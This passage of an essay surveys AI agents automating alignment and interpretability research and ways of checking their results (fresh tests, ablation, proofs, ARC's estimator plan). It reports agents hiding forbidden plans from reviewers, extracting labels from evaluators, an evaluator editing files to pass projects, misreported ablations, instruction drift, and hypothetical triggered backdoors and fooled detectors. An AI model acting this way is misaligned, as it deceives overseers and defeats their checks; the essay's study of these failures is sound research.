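Familiar techniques also make the methods easier to follow. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The methods did become more complicated over time, according to ratings by Claude Sonnet 5. Later methods also performed better, but among methods from the same stage of a search, the more complicated ones performed little or no better. This resembles bloat, although the ratings measure the complexity of the papers' methods,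 not program length.

Deliberate concealment is the more serious problem. A second kind of monitor read the agents' full records after each search, including their written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. Most were fairly harmless. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. But in eight, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. One had built training data that copied a benchmark and reasoned, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern if I diversify the phrasings." None of these eight reached the top three on a leaderboard. But an agent that writes a clear description to get past a reviewer defeats the purpose of asking for one, and a more careful agent might not reveal the plan in its reasoning.

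### Learning from a weaker teacher

Wen and Kirchner had already worked on a similar study, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026). The agents had to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, which will often be wrong. This stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

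(student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

On the main task, choosing the better of two chatbot responses, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. If the teacher were right 60 per cent of the time and a student trained on correct labels were right 80 per cent of the time, a score of 0.23 would mean that the new student was right 64.6 per cent of the time, and a score of 0.97 would mean 79.4 per cent.

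One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, works as follows. It first looks inside the strong model for a direction that separates better from worse responses, without using any correct labels. It then trains the model mainly on examples where this direction agrees with the teacher. After that it makes small random changes to the weights and moves towards the changes that increase

(1 − |*p* − (1 − *q*)|) × |2*p* − 1|

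where *p* is the probability the model gives to the first response being better, and *q* is the same probability after the two responses swap places. Finally, it combines the predictions of 16 models trained in this way.

The formula gives higher scores to answers that are confident and don't depend on the order of the responses. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, the result is 0.8. If a model always favours the first response, with both at 0.9, the result is only 0.16. This should help because order has nothing to do with quality. However, a model that consistently prefers the worse response, with *p* at 0.1 and *q* at 0.9, also gets 0.8, so this step could strengthen a stable bias, such as a preference for long responses. People can therefore explain this part of the method quite well, including where it should stop working.

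Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding, allowing changes only to their settings. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. It relied heavily on the strong model's judgement before training, and that judgement was much weaker on code. They also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production training system, using a method that estimates which of the teacher's labels are wrong. The improvement was half a point, which could easily have been noise. They think the model's preferences between responses, at least as they measured them, were too weak to correct the labels.

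These failures show why an explanation is useful in practice. Someone who knows that a method depends on good judgement before training can test that judgement first, which takes much less effort than running the whole method and finding that it fails.

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct. On code, they ran the programs to see which worked, so they no longer needed the teacher. Some extracted the correct labels from the evaluator by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours.

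The agents could submit as often as they liked, so the 0.97 partly reflects tuning to the data used for scoring. The transfer to mathematics and code is better evidence that the best method contains a real idea.

Wen and colleagues call some of the methods "alien" but say that people could still understand all of them, and that understanding them took far less time than inventing them would have. They report that the methods' complexity grew early in the search and then levelled off, while the score kept rising. They attribute this to the agents' habit of running ablations, which removed most of the useless parts. They still expect that searches rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that people struggle to verify, and they suggest training agents to keep their work legible.

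### Better tools for looking inside models

Agents have improved interpretability tools too. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes an overnight run in which Claude worked on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into features. The true features of a real language model aren't known in advance, so the run used *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark of artificial data whose correct features are known. Autoencoders were scored by F1, which is high only if they detect most of the times a feature is active and raise few false alarms.

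By morning, Claude had raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, with occasional human input, the score reached 0.97, matching a set of simple classifiers trained with the correct answers, which the researcher had considered a ceiling. Part of the gain came from an algorithm Claude found in a 2010 paper on representing data as combinations of a few basic patterns. Claude adapted it into a new way for the autoencoder to detect features. The researcher had never heard of the algorithm, but people can learn it from the paper.

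The gain is less certain to carry over to real models. In the discussion under the post, the researcher planning the follow-up tests suspected that Claude had tuned its design to this artificial dataset. *SynthSAEBench* reports a precedent, in which one flexible type of autoencoder got better at reconstructing the data by exploiting noise from overlapping features, without learning the true features. F1 would catch that fault because it checks the features directly, but it can't show whether a design depends on how the data was generated.

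In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), AlphaEvolve redesigned probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. It started from a probe that takes weighted averages over the words of a text, and removed about half of that probe's remaining test error. Early in the run, it rediscovered MultiMax, a design that uses the highest value in the text instead of an average. This makes sense for a long document with one suspicious sentence, because an average could dilute the signal. The final version uses both the highest and the lowest values, along with adjustable gates and penalties that discourage redundant measurements. An engineer can follow each of these parts, but would need an ablation to find out how much each contributes.

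*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can use such tools well. For each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, an agent had to find the best match among 131,072 features of a sparse autoencoder. The agent could write its own test texts and see which features responded.

The best agents were nearly as good as experts at finding features that respond to the right texts, scoring 92.9 out of 100 compared with 98.9. They did much worse when the feature also had to change the model's output as expected. For example, turning up a Portuguese feature should make the model write in Portuguese. On this test, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts' features scored 57.8. The agents often designed sensible comparisons but then misread the measurements. Their conclusions can mislead people, because an agent can label a feature convincingly even if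 the feature has little influence on what the model does.

### Checking the agents' research by running it

A readable account of an experiment can also be wrong. Chenhao Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave the example of agents that say they have run an ablation when there is no ablation in their code. His group built MechEvalAgent, an agent that reads a piece of interpretability research and then runs the code. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, describe its three checks:

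- *Coherence*: does the code follow the plan, and do the results support the conclusions?
- *Reproducibility*: does the code run, and does an independent repeat give the same results?
- *Generalisation*: do the findings hold for a new model, new data or a related task?

The group applied it to 30 projects. Agents had tried to repeat known results in ten and had worked on open questions in another ten, and people had written the remaining ten. Over 90 per cent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80 per cent failed at least one coherence check. The group used a strict standard, running each evaluation three times and counting a failure in any run as a failure.

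Some of the faults were obvious. Many of the projects looked for a *circuit*, a small part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. One agent claimed that its evidence "strongly supports" its circuit for working out which person in a sentence receives something. On its own, the circuit scored −4.2 per cent of the full model's performance, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong person. In another project, removing the circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random parts of the network. A third reported a correlation of 0.66, but repeating the experiment gave 0.72, because the agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so.

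MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80 per cent of the checks. It caught 67 of the 87 problems the experts found, and another 51 they had missed. When the researchers stopped it from running code, agreement fell to about 45 per cent on average. This is strong evidence that reading the report and the code is a poor substitute for running the code.

The comparison with people is less reliable because the three experts were authors of the paper, and only one expert reviewed each project. In early runs, the evaluator also sometimes edited a project's files to justify passing it, against its instructions, and the group had to restrict its access. Tan acknowledged in his talk that nobody yet knows how to evaluate an evaluator like this one.

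### Scoring interpretability by its usefulness

Advocates of another approach argue that agents could automate interpretability if the score measured how much a method helps with other tasks, rather than the quality of its explanations. One agent would study a network and describe it in any form. A second agent, which can't be retrained, would use the description to make predictions about the network. The score would depend on how much faster or more accurate the second agent was with the description than when it could only test the network's behaviour.

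The tasks would have to be slow to solve by brute force but easy to check. For example, the second agent might predict how well the network could do with the best possible prompt, or whether a jailbreak that works on one request will work on others. The first agent wouldn't know which tasks were coming, so it couldn't prepare a separate trick for each. Around 25 tasks, split between the search and the final test, might be enough.

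The advocates rule out language models as judges because a search would learn the judge's biases. But this also rules out some of the most important uses, such as searching directly for situations where a model would behave badly, since a language model usually has to decide what counts as bad. They also expect the approach to work only for problems with a well-defined measure of success, and they know of no such measure for a model's willingness to accept correction. A description that helps with short tasks may miss a goal that the model pursues over a much longer period. Clever behavioural tests might even beat every method that looks inside the network.

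The description might also make no sense to people, even if a second agent could use it to predict jailbreaks. The advocates accept that the winning method might not count as interpretability in the usual sense. They hope researchers would eventually learn from it, but think this could take more than a year.

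## Checking a tool by fresh tests, ablation and proof

Even if no one understands a tool, people can test it on new cases, remove parts of it to see what changes, and try to prove things about it. The score that led the search to choose the tool is the weakest evidence in its favour.

### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a search tries 1,000 candidate estimators, each with a true accuracy of 80 out of 100. The evaluator tests each one on its own random set of cases, so the scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The winner will therefore score about 86.5, and anyone who sees only that score will think the search found a better estimator. This bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.5 standard deviations for ten to 2.5 for a hundred and 3.9 for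 ten thousand.

Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If quality and noise are normally distributed with standard deviations *t* and *s*, the genuine share of the lead is on average *t*²/(*t*² + *s*²). If both are 2, the winner among 1,000 candidates scores about 89 but has a true accuracy of about 84.6. As a search settles on similar programs, *t* shrinks, and luck accounts for more of each new record.

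A search loop can inflate a test score more than picking the best of many random guesses does, because it keeps each lucky change and builds on it. Suppose a program stores a guessed answer to each of 100 yes-or-no questions. The best of 1,000 sets of random guesses will get about 66 right. If a search instead changes one randomly chosen answer at a time and keeps each change that raises the score, it will typically get all 100 right after about 450 rounds, though the stored answers are no help with any other question. Some of Wen and colleagues' agents extracted correct labels from their evaluator in much the same way.

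### Fresh tests

The remedy is to choose the winner first and then score it on cases not used in the search. The luck that helped it win doesn't carry over, so the new score is right on average. In the first example, the new score would be 80, give or take 2, and a larger test would narrow that range.

A set of fresh cases works only once. If someone runs five equally good finalists on it and reports the highest score, that score will again be too high, by about 1.2 standard deviations. If they resume the search after a disappointing result, the fresh cases have become part of the search.

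Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, followed this rule strictly. The task was to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into one better forecast. The agent, Claude Code, could edit only one script. A locked evaluator gave the script past data only and measured its error over 65 quarters ending in 2016, and a log recorded every attempt. Three separate runs made 661 attempts between them. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 after the runs had ended, and scored each winner on them once. The figures below are errors relative to a simple average of the forecasters, so anything under 1 is an improvement:

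| Run | During the search | Fresh data | Fresh data without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

Run 2 seemed to halve the error, but on fresh data it reduced the error by about a fifth. Run 3 did worse than the simple average. Selection bias may not explain all of this. The later period included the pandemic, and without 2020 Run 1 kept almost all of its advantage. The fresh test is also so small that a method no better than the simple average would match even Run 2's result about one time in eight. Shin adds that the language model might have learned about the years after 2016 during its training, so the data may not have been entirely fresh.

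The locked evaluator couldn't enforce instructions written in English. Shin had told the agent to tune one forecasting method and not to combine it with others. All three runs drifted from these instructions as improvements became harder to find. The final scores alone wouldn't have revealed this, but the log shows when it happened in each run.

### When the fresh test shares the flaw

A fresh test removes the effect of luck on a score, but it can't fix a score that measures the wrong thing. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people make it a target. AtCoder's private tests could expose some of the overfitted programs in EvoTrace only because those tests still measured what the contest was meant to measure.

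In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) had language models search for programs that solve 3-SAT puzzles. Each puzzle has a set of variables that can be true or false, and a long list of conditions. Each condition states a value for three of the variables, and at least one of the three must have its stated value. Large puzzles take a long time to test, so the original scoring method, which a person wrote, fitted a curve to the results on smaller puzzles to predict how much computation a puzzle with 2,000 variables would need.

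That score ranked design 247 second out of 414, although nobody had run it on puzzles with more than 320 variables. Its results on small puzzles happened to follow a smooth, favourable curve almost perfectly. Design 340, which had solved puzzles with 1,810 variables, came sixth. A fresh test on new puzzles of the same small sizes would probably have given much the same curve, so this score would have confirmed the ranking without adding evidence about large puzzles.

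To fix this, the group had a language model write more scores, bringing the total to 42, and combined their rankings by a vote. The vote gave more weight to scores that agreed with most of the others. Design 247 fell to 172nd. But a majority can share a mistake, especially when one language model wrote nearly all the scores. A block of 23 similar scores held 74 per cent of the weight. The evidence that voting improves the search itself is mixed. Of two runs that used only the original score, one found the fastest solver in the study and the other stalled at 640 variables.

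Design 340 then passed a test on new puzzles with 1,810 variables, where it typically needed 125,000 steps, compared with 3.1 million for an older solver that the group had tuned. However, these puzzles were all *planted*, meaning the software had picked a solution first and then written conditions to fit it. On hard unplanted puzzles with 640 variables, design 340 was slower than the older solver, needing 124,000 steps compared with 71,000. It was still faster on an easier unplanted set.

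So the fresh test was right for planted puzzles but wrong for some others. Similarly, ARC's final tests on new random networks can't show how an estimator will perform on a trained network.

### Taking a program apart

A fresh test treats the program as a sealed box. Three other checks look at its parts, and a toy estimator is enough to show how they work. This one estimates the average of *x*² from the mean *m* and standard deviation *s* of *x*, without sampling any values of *x*:

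```
square = m * m
spread = 0.75 * s * s
extra  = 0.001 * s
return square + spread + extra
```

The correct answer is *m*² + *s*² for any distribution. When *m* is 10 and *s* is 2, that is 104, but the program returns 103.002.

*Ablation* removes one part at a time. Without `square`, the error rises from about 1 to 101. Without `spread`, it rises to 4, and without `extra`, it hardly changes. These results rank the parts by how much the answer depends on them, but they do not show that `spread` is wrong.

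Ablation can also miss a part that matters. If the program calculated `spread` by two routes and used the larger result, removing either route alone would change nothing, and someone might conclude that both were useless. Removing parts in pairs would reveal this, but a program with 20 parts has 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations of parts.

The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the removed part. Design 340 differs from the older solver mainly in a term that multiplies five factors and nudges the solver towards conditions it has long failed to satisfy. Zhang and colleagues replaced each factor in turn with 1. For three of the factors, this reduced the largest puzzles the solver could usually finish from 1,810 variables to 905 or 453. For the other two, the size stayed the same but the number of steps rose by 19 and 15 per cent.

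The three factors probably matter, but the test exaggerates the importance of at least one. That factor never exceeds about 0.16, so replacing it with 1 makes the whole term at least six times as strong. Some of the damage may come from this extra strength rather than from losing the factor. Rescaling the term after each removal would have separated the two effects. The code also calls this factor a band, with a lower and an upper edge, which is misleading because automatic tuning moved the lower edge above the upper one. With sharp edges the band would be empty, but its edges are gradual and overlap, which leaves a faint bump.

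The result of an ablation can also depend on which data it uses. Shin compared Run 3's final program with an earlier version that didn't blend in a second forecasting method. The final program had a lower relative error on the search data (0.808 against 0.869) but a higher one on fresh data (1.089 against 1.020), though the versions also differed in a few settings. Someone who ran the ablation only on the search data would have had reason to keep the blend, which probably did harm. In Run 2, by contrast, fresh data confirmed that most of the gain came from one part, a correction based on the method's most recent error. Without it, the relative error rose from 0.811 to 0.990.

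*Substitution* replaces a quantity inside the program with its true value. In the toy estimator, `spread` is 3 but the true variance is 4. Putting in 4 reduces the final error from about 1 to 0.002, so nearly all the error came from the `spread` line. Substitution is more informative than ablation because it shows where a program goes wrong, but someone has to know the true value. They can get it by sampling for a small random network, but may have no way to get it when the quantity is the probability of a very rare event inside a large model.

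*Simplification* tries to find a shorter program that does the same job. Deleting `extra` barely worsens the toy estimator. Changing 0.75 to 1 then turns it into *m*² + *s*², which a reader can recognise as a standard identity. The program is now explained as well as readable, because the identity shows why it works for every distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*.

Larger programs seldom simplify this neatly, and simplifying them can make them perform worse at first. On the way to design 340, the solver grew from 13 adjustable settings to 24, and the most complicated version could only solve puzzles with up to 320 variables. The language model then removed most of the additions, which brought the solver back to 13 settings. This simpler version reached 640 variables, half the best size its ancestors had reached. A search that built only on its best design so far would have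 discarded it, but later designs built on it reached 1,810 variables.

Like parsimony pressure, simplification can also remove a check for a rare situation that the tests never include.

### Two errors that cancel

Here is another version of the toy estimator, with two mistakes in it:

```
return m * m + 1.25 * s * s - 1
```

The variance term is 25 per cent too large, and the 1 has no justification. When *m* is 10 and *s* is 2, the variance term is 5 instead of 4, subtracting 1 makes up the difference, and the answer is exactly right. If *s* was 2 throughout the search and the fresh test, the program passes perfectly. Ablation and substitution then give these results:

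| Change | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 0 |
| Remove the −1 | 105 | 1 |
| Use the true variance | 103 | 1 |
| Do both | 104 | 0 |

The ablation makes the −1 look essential, and the substitution makes the true variance look harmful. Someone who tried only one change at a time would keep both mistakes. When *s* is 4, the mistakes no longer cancel, and the program returns 119 instead of 116.

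trim_qewas ran into this problem in ARC's contest, where using the true variances made the final answer much worse. One way to avoid it is to compare the intermediate value with the truth, not just the final answer. In the toy program, the variance of a quantity whose standard deviation is 2 should be 4, not 5. Another way is to vary *s* and check whether the answer stays right. Both checks are easy when there are two mistakes in one line, but much harder in a long program where a dozen fitted constants may be compensating for one another's errors.

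### What a proof checker establishes

All these checks cover only the cases that someone tried, whereas a proof can cover infinitely many. If Lean has checked a proof, people can rely on it without following its steps, but they still have to know exactly what it proves.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example of how this can go wrong in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses its type for natural numbers, which includes zero. The resulting statement looks like Fermat's theorem but is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it, but a badly written statement can also be true and much weaker than its author intended. Buzzard also notes that OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its mathematical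 results in October 2026, and that for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.

A proof checker is software, so it can have bugs. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models got very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner hasn't seen an agent do this without being asked. In response to the worry, he built a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false result.

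### Seventeen million lines

People soon needed that checker. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. He had found it with Claude, and the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Two tools had confirmed that it proves Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted beforehand.

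Someone who only wants to know what Alpöge proved needs to read very few of those lines. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* maps all 175,187 files. Two short files contain the whole claim, and the rest are the proof. A safety guarantee could have the same form, with a short statement that engineers read carefully and a long proof that they leave to the checker.

Attempts to shorten the proof by deletion achieved little. One project used software to find code that the final theorem didn't depend on. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, this could remove only about 8 per cent of the lines, and the trimmed version never compiled. Dehaye (2026) reports in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* that another project cut about a fifth. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released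 a version of about 76,000 lines, all written by Claude. Sernau said he had expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications that cut across the old files, and condensed the result again. Some parts needed completely new arguments.

The final theorem depended on most of the original, yet over 99 per cent of it turned out to be unnecessary. Ablation would have marked nearly every file as essential. A long evolved program could likewise use every part even though a far shorter program could do the same job.

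Sernau's team recommends that people read a longer edition instead of the shortest, compact one. This readable edition has a clearer structure, a guide and about 300,000 lines of code, roughly four times as many as the compact edition. Further shortening has been slow. Dehaye counted more than 2,000 accepted changes to the readable edition in its first two days, but they reduced the number of results that the final theorem depends on by only 1.5 per cent.

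None of this has explained the proof yet. The short version came with a warning that no mathematician had read it all the way through. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working guide in ordinary mathematical language, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler statements but doesn't yet prove any of them outright. The Riemann hypothesis is verified about as thoroughly as anything in mathematics, but people are still working out why it is true.

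### A proof that experts have read

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a contrasting case. It implies that, for most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), describes how the company's research system found a proof on the third day of a run, using an unreleased Anthropic model. After Lean accepted the proof, four researchers who had settled a special case in August read it in full, sent comments, and wrote their own account of it for other experts.

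In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026), Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, gave two reasons for believing the AI's proof before he had understood it himself. It had a Lean certificate, and experts had gone over it and understood it.

The second reason adds little to the first for deciding whether the theorem is true, but it helps with almost everything else. Because the four researchers can say which earlier work the proof extends, they are well placed to judge which other problems its ideas might solve and where they would fail. They had the advantage of already knowing the special case. Other AI proofs have been much harder to read, even with a paper attached. When OpenAI released a proof of another famous conjecture in October, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, found much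 of the paper unclear. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her comparing it to the work of someone on psychedelics.

### A counterexample that ARC only partly digested

The OpenAI model's counterexample to ARC's conjecture about finite sums of squared errors falls somewhere in between. Hilton and colleagues had worked on the conjecture for about six months and were about to publish when the counterexample arrived.

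Lean confirmed that the counterexample was valid, but not how much it mattered. Some counterexamples depend only on careless wording, which researchers can correct before carrying on. ARC's team had to study this one until they were confident that it was a fundamental obstacle and that it didn't refute their weaker conjecture, the matching sampling principle. By then they understood it well enough to decide what to work on next, which was all they needed, so they stopped. They haven't written the argument up properly, and a language model generated the summary in their note.

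They also had to judge how much the formal result proves. The counterexample disproves only a version of the conjecture that counts how often an estimator reads its input. Hilton and colleagues think ARC's main conjecture, which is about computing time, is very likely false too, but say that disproving it may require an extra assumption about which problems are hard to compute.

ARC now thinks it was a strategic mistake to put so much work into the conjecture, because it could have predicted that AI systems would be good at such a precisely stated problem. It has moved effort towards conceptual work, where people still have to decide what the right statement is.

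### What a proof about an estimator can cover

For estimators too, someone chooses a distribution of inputs, and a proof can then bound the estimator's error for that distribution. The simplified toy estimator's formula, *m*² + *s*², is exact for every distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. A proof can also allow for uncertainty about the mean and variance. If the true mean is within 0.1 of 10 and the true variance is within 0.2 of 4, the estimate of 104 is off by at most 2.21.

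ARC has results of this kind for harder problems. The paper it released with the note gives mechanistic estimators that beat sampling for several kinds of structure. One estimates what fraction of possible assignments satisfy a random puzzle similar to 3-SAT.

Many such results concern averages over random structures, so individual structures can be exceptions. Suppose a proof shows that an estimator's squared error, averaged over all random networks of some size, is at most 10 billionths. Then at most one network in a hundred can have a squared error of 1,000 billionths or more, since otherwise the average would be higher. But a laboratory's trained network isn't a random draw from that collection, so it could be one of the exceptions. The theorems that Heraty and ely2sh proved during the contest likewise concern idealised or infinitely wide random networks.

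A proof can't establish that the chosen distribution is the right one. Suppose a laboratory proves that its model fails on at most one in a million inputs drawn from a distribution *P* that resembles its users' requests. After release, one request in a thousand comes from a source that *P* left out, such as a new kind of software that calls the model automatically. If the model fails on every one of those, the theorem is still true, but the model's failure rate is about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the proven limit.

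If no event's probability differs by more than *ε* between *P* and the real distribution, the real failure rate is at most the proven limit plus *ε*. A proven limit of one in a million is therefore not much use unless *ε* is about that small too. The laboratory can look for evidence of this in records of how people use the model, but it would need millions of records to notice a kind of request that rare, and the records would only cover past use.

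## Whether a safety tool must be understood by people

A laboratory may be unable to prove that a tool is reliable, or unsure that its proof covers the way people will use the model. It might still trust the tool if somebody understood why it worked. The argument that people need this understanding has three premises:

1. Safety tools matter most in cases where nobody can check their answers.
2. Success in cases that people can check doesn't guarantee success in the others.
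3. An explanation of why a tool works tells people whether its success will carry over.

This argument doesn't apply to many useful tools, because people can check them well enough. A laboratory that wants its model to ignore instructions hidden in web pages can hide some instructions and watch what the model does. The argument applies to failures that are very rare or that occur only when the model isn't being tested. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A tester who thinks of this can fake the date, but nobody can think of every possible trigger.

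### From one in a thousand to one in a billion

Suppose a network gives each input a danger score, and it fails whenever the score passes some threshold. The scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so one in a thousand is above 3.09 and one in a billion is above 6.00. A search produces an estimator that calculates the standard deviation from the weights and then works out the chance of passing the threshold. But the program leaves out a small term, and its standard deviation comes out as 0.95. Its estimates are therefore too low, and the last column gives the number that would correct each one:

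| True failure rate | Random inputs needed to confirm it within about 10% | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | × 1.40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | × 1.75 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | × 2.21 |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | × 7.3 |

If the search uses only failures with a probability of one in a thousand, it can fix the program by multiplying the final answer by 1.75 or by dividing the standard deviation by 0.95. Both versions get a perfect score and are equally long. For failures with a probability of one in a billion, the version with the corrected standard deviation is still right, but the version that multiplies by 1.75 gives an answer about four times too low. Anyone who knew where the original error came from would know which version to use.

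A laboratory could also avoid this mistake without explaining anything. If it repeated the test at one in a hundred and at one in ten thousand, it would see the correction change from 1.40 to 2.21 and know not to rely on a fixed number. Varied tests can therefore partly substitute for an explanation.

Testing on random inputs can miss rare failures. Suppose one input in 100 million contains a trigger that always makes the network fail. The true failure rate at the higher threshold would then be 11 in a billion, so even the corrected program's estimate would be 11 times too low. A million random inputs would have only a 1 per cent chance of including the trigger, and the rates in the first three rows would hardly change.

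An explanation of the program wouldn't reveal the trigger either. It would only show that the estimate is right if the scores follow a bell curve, even at the extremes. To find out whether this network meets that condition, someone would still have to understand the network as well as the estimator. So the third premise is too strong. It also assumes that the explanation is correct, and the contestants who ran networks on 66,048 directions had a popular explanation that turned out to be mostly wrong.

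*Importance sampling* can also make some otherwise uncheckable cases checkable. It picks inputs that are more likely to cause failures, then weights the results to correct for this. If the laboratory could draw danger scores centred on 6.00, about 700 draws would be as informative as 100 billion ordinary ones. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton's team compared several methods on language models with one to four layers. The best black-box methods, which don't look inside the network, beat a method that does, which in turn beat plain sampling. But importance sampling needs some way to find inputs that raise the danger score, and a trigger may have no effect on the score until all of it is present.

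### An explanation that nobody reads

ARC agrees that testing can't rule out the rarest failures and that something has to understand the network, but it doesn't think this has to be a person. Neyman and colleagues expect most networks to contain mathematical structures "far too complex to allow for a full human understanding." They imagine giving an estimator an explanation written in a formal language. This explanation might be as long as the network and just as hard to read.

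In outline, the plan has four parts:

1. While a model trains, another program watches and records the structure that training adds to the weights.
2. The estimator uses this record as advice, together with a description of the inputs the model will receive.
3. It estimates how often a *catastrophe detector*, a separate program that judges the model's outputs, would report a catastrophe.
4. Further training adjusts the model to lower that estimate, while another process looks for kinds of input that raise it.

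Watching the training matters because the finished weights may be unreadable even to a machine. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no realistic amount of computing could extract anything from the code beyond what the program does. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying them after training would be hopeless, so Winer thinks the structure has to be recorded as it forms. This might double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

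The estimator must also follow a strict rule, which in Winer's version forbids it from ever assuming that behaviour it hasn't seen resembles behaviour it has seen, whether in the whole network or in any part of it. Alignment Research Center's *ARC progress update*, the forum edition of Neyman and colleagues' essay, gives an example. Suppose a rough calculation suggests that a network outputs 1 half the time, but it outputs 1 on all of a hundred test inputs. A sampler would conclude that the network always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimator would keep its estimate close to a half until the explanation included a structural reason for those results. This caution makes sense for a network that might behave well only when someone is testing it, though it seems absurd for most other purposes.

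An explanation could pass a test just by stating the answer, as some of the evolved models in Agentic-imodels did. ARC's remedy is to require a single explanation to help with randomly chosen questions about the network, because an explanation that only listed answers would have far too many to store.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also doesn't require the estimator to check that the explanation is true. It gives two reasons. First, a solution would already come with a guarantee of accuracy, averaged over the randomness of training. Second, training might try many networks and keep one whose failure rate is high purely by chance. The program that tracked training could report this but might have no short way to prove it. So neither a person nor the estimator would verify the explanation, and people would rely instead on a theorem about the procedure that wrote it.

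No such theorem exists for networks like the ones companies deploy. ARC's published method for multilayer networks applies to networks with random weights. Hilton compares this to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and he expects the inductive step, which would deal with training, to be much harder. Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag."

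### What people would still have to understand

Even if the plan worked, people would have to know what the detector counts as a catastrophe. Neyman and colleagues suggest building the detector from a team of language models that investigate each output, but they note that a smarter model could fool it. The estimator would then accurately estimate how often the detector reports a catastrophe, rather than how often one happens. ARC hopes to solve this by flagging cases where the detector reports no catastrophe for an unusual reason. Winer says that nobody has turned this idea into a precise conjecture, and that it has mostly been set aside for now.

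People also have to choose the distribution of inputs. Studying a model's weights won't reveal how often its users ask for help with homework, so someone has to measure that. Winer is comfortable with learning about users from samples, because training has optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nobody has optimised the outside world in this way. This reasoning is less convincing when attackers choose the inputs, although ARC's plan includes a search for harmful kinds of input that is meant to help with that.

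Finally, someone has to know why the estimator can be trusted, and the estimators from ARC's contest don't yet meet this requirement. For example, using 504aldo's fitted table on a trained network would mean assuming that unmeasured networks resemble measured ones. Winer's rule forbids a similar assumption about inputs.

skye_nygaard's evenly spread inputs have a clearer principle. But they are the same for every network, so they would almost certainly miss a trigger that occurs once in 100 million inputs. People can understand an estimator very well and still have no reason to use it for rare failures.

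### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Researchers who study trained networks also disagree about how much understanding to aim for. The ambitious view is that they should try to work out a network's whole algorithm, because a partial account may leave out the part that causes a disaster. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to do more of this work, but in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) it announced that it had moved to solving specific problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and judging its progress by experiment.

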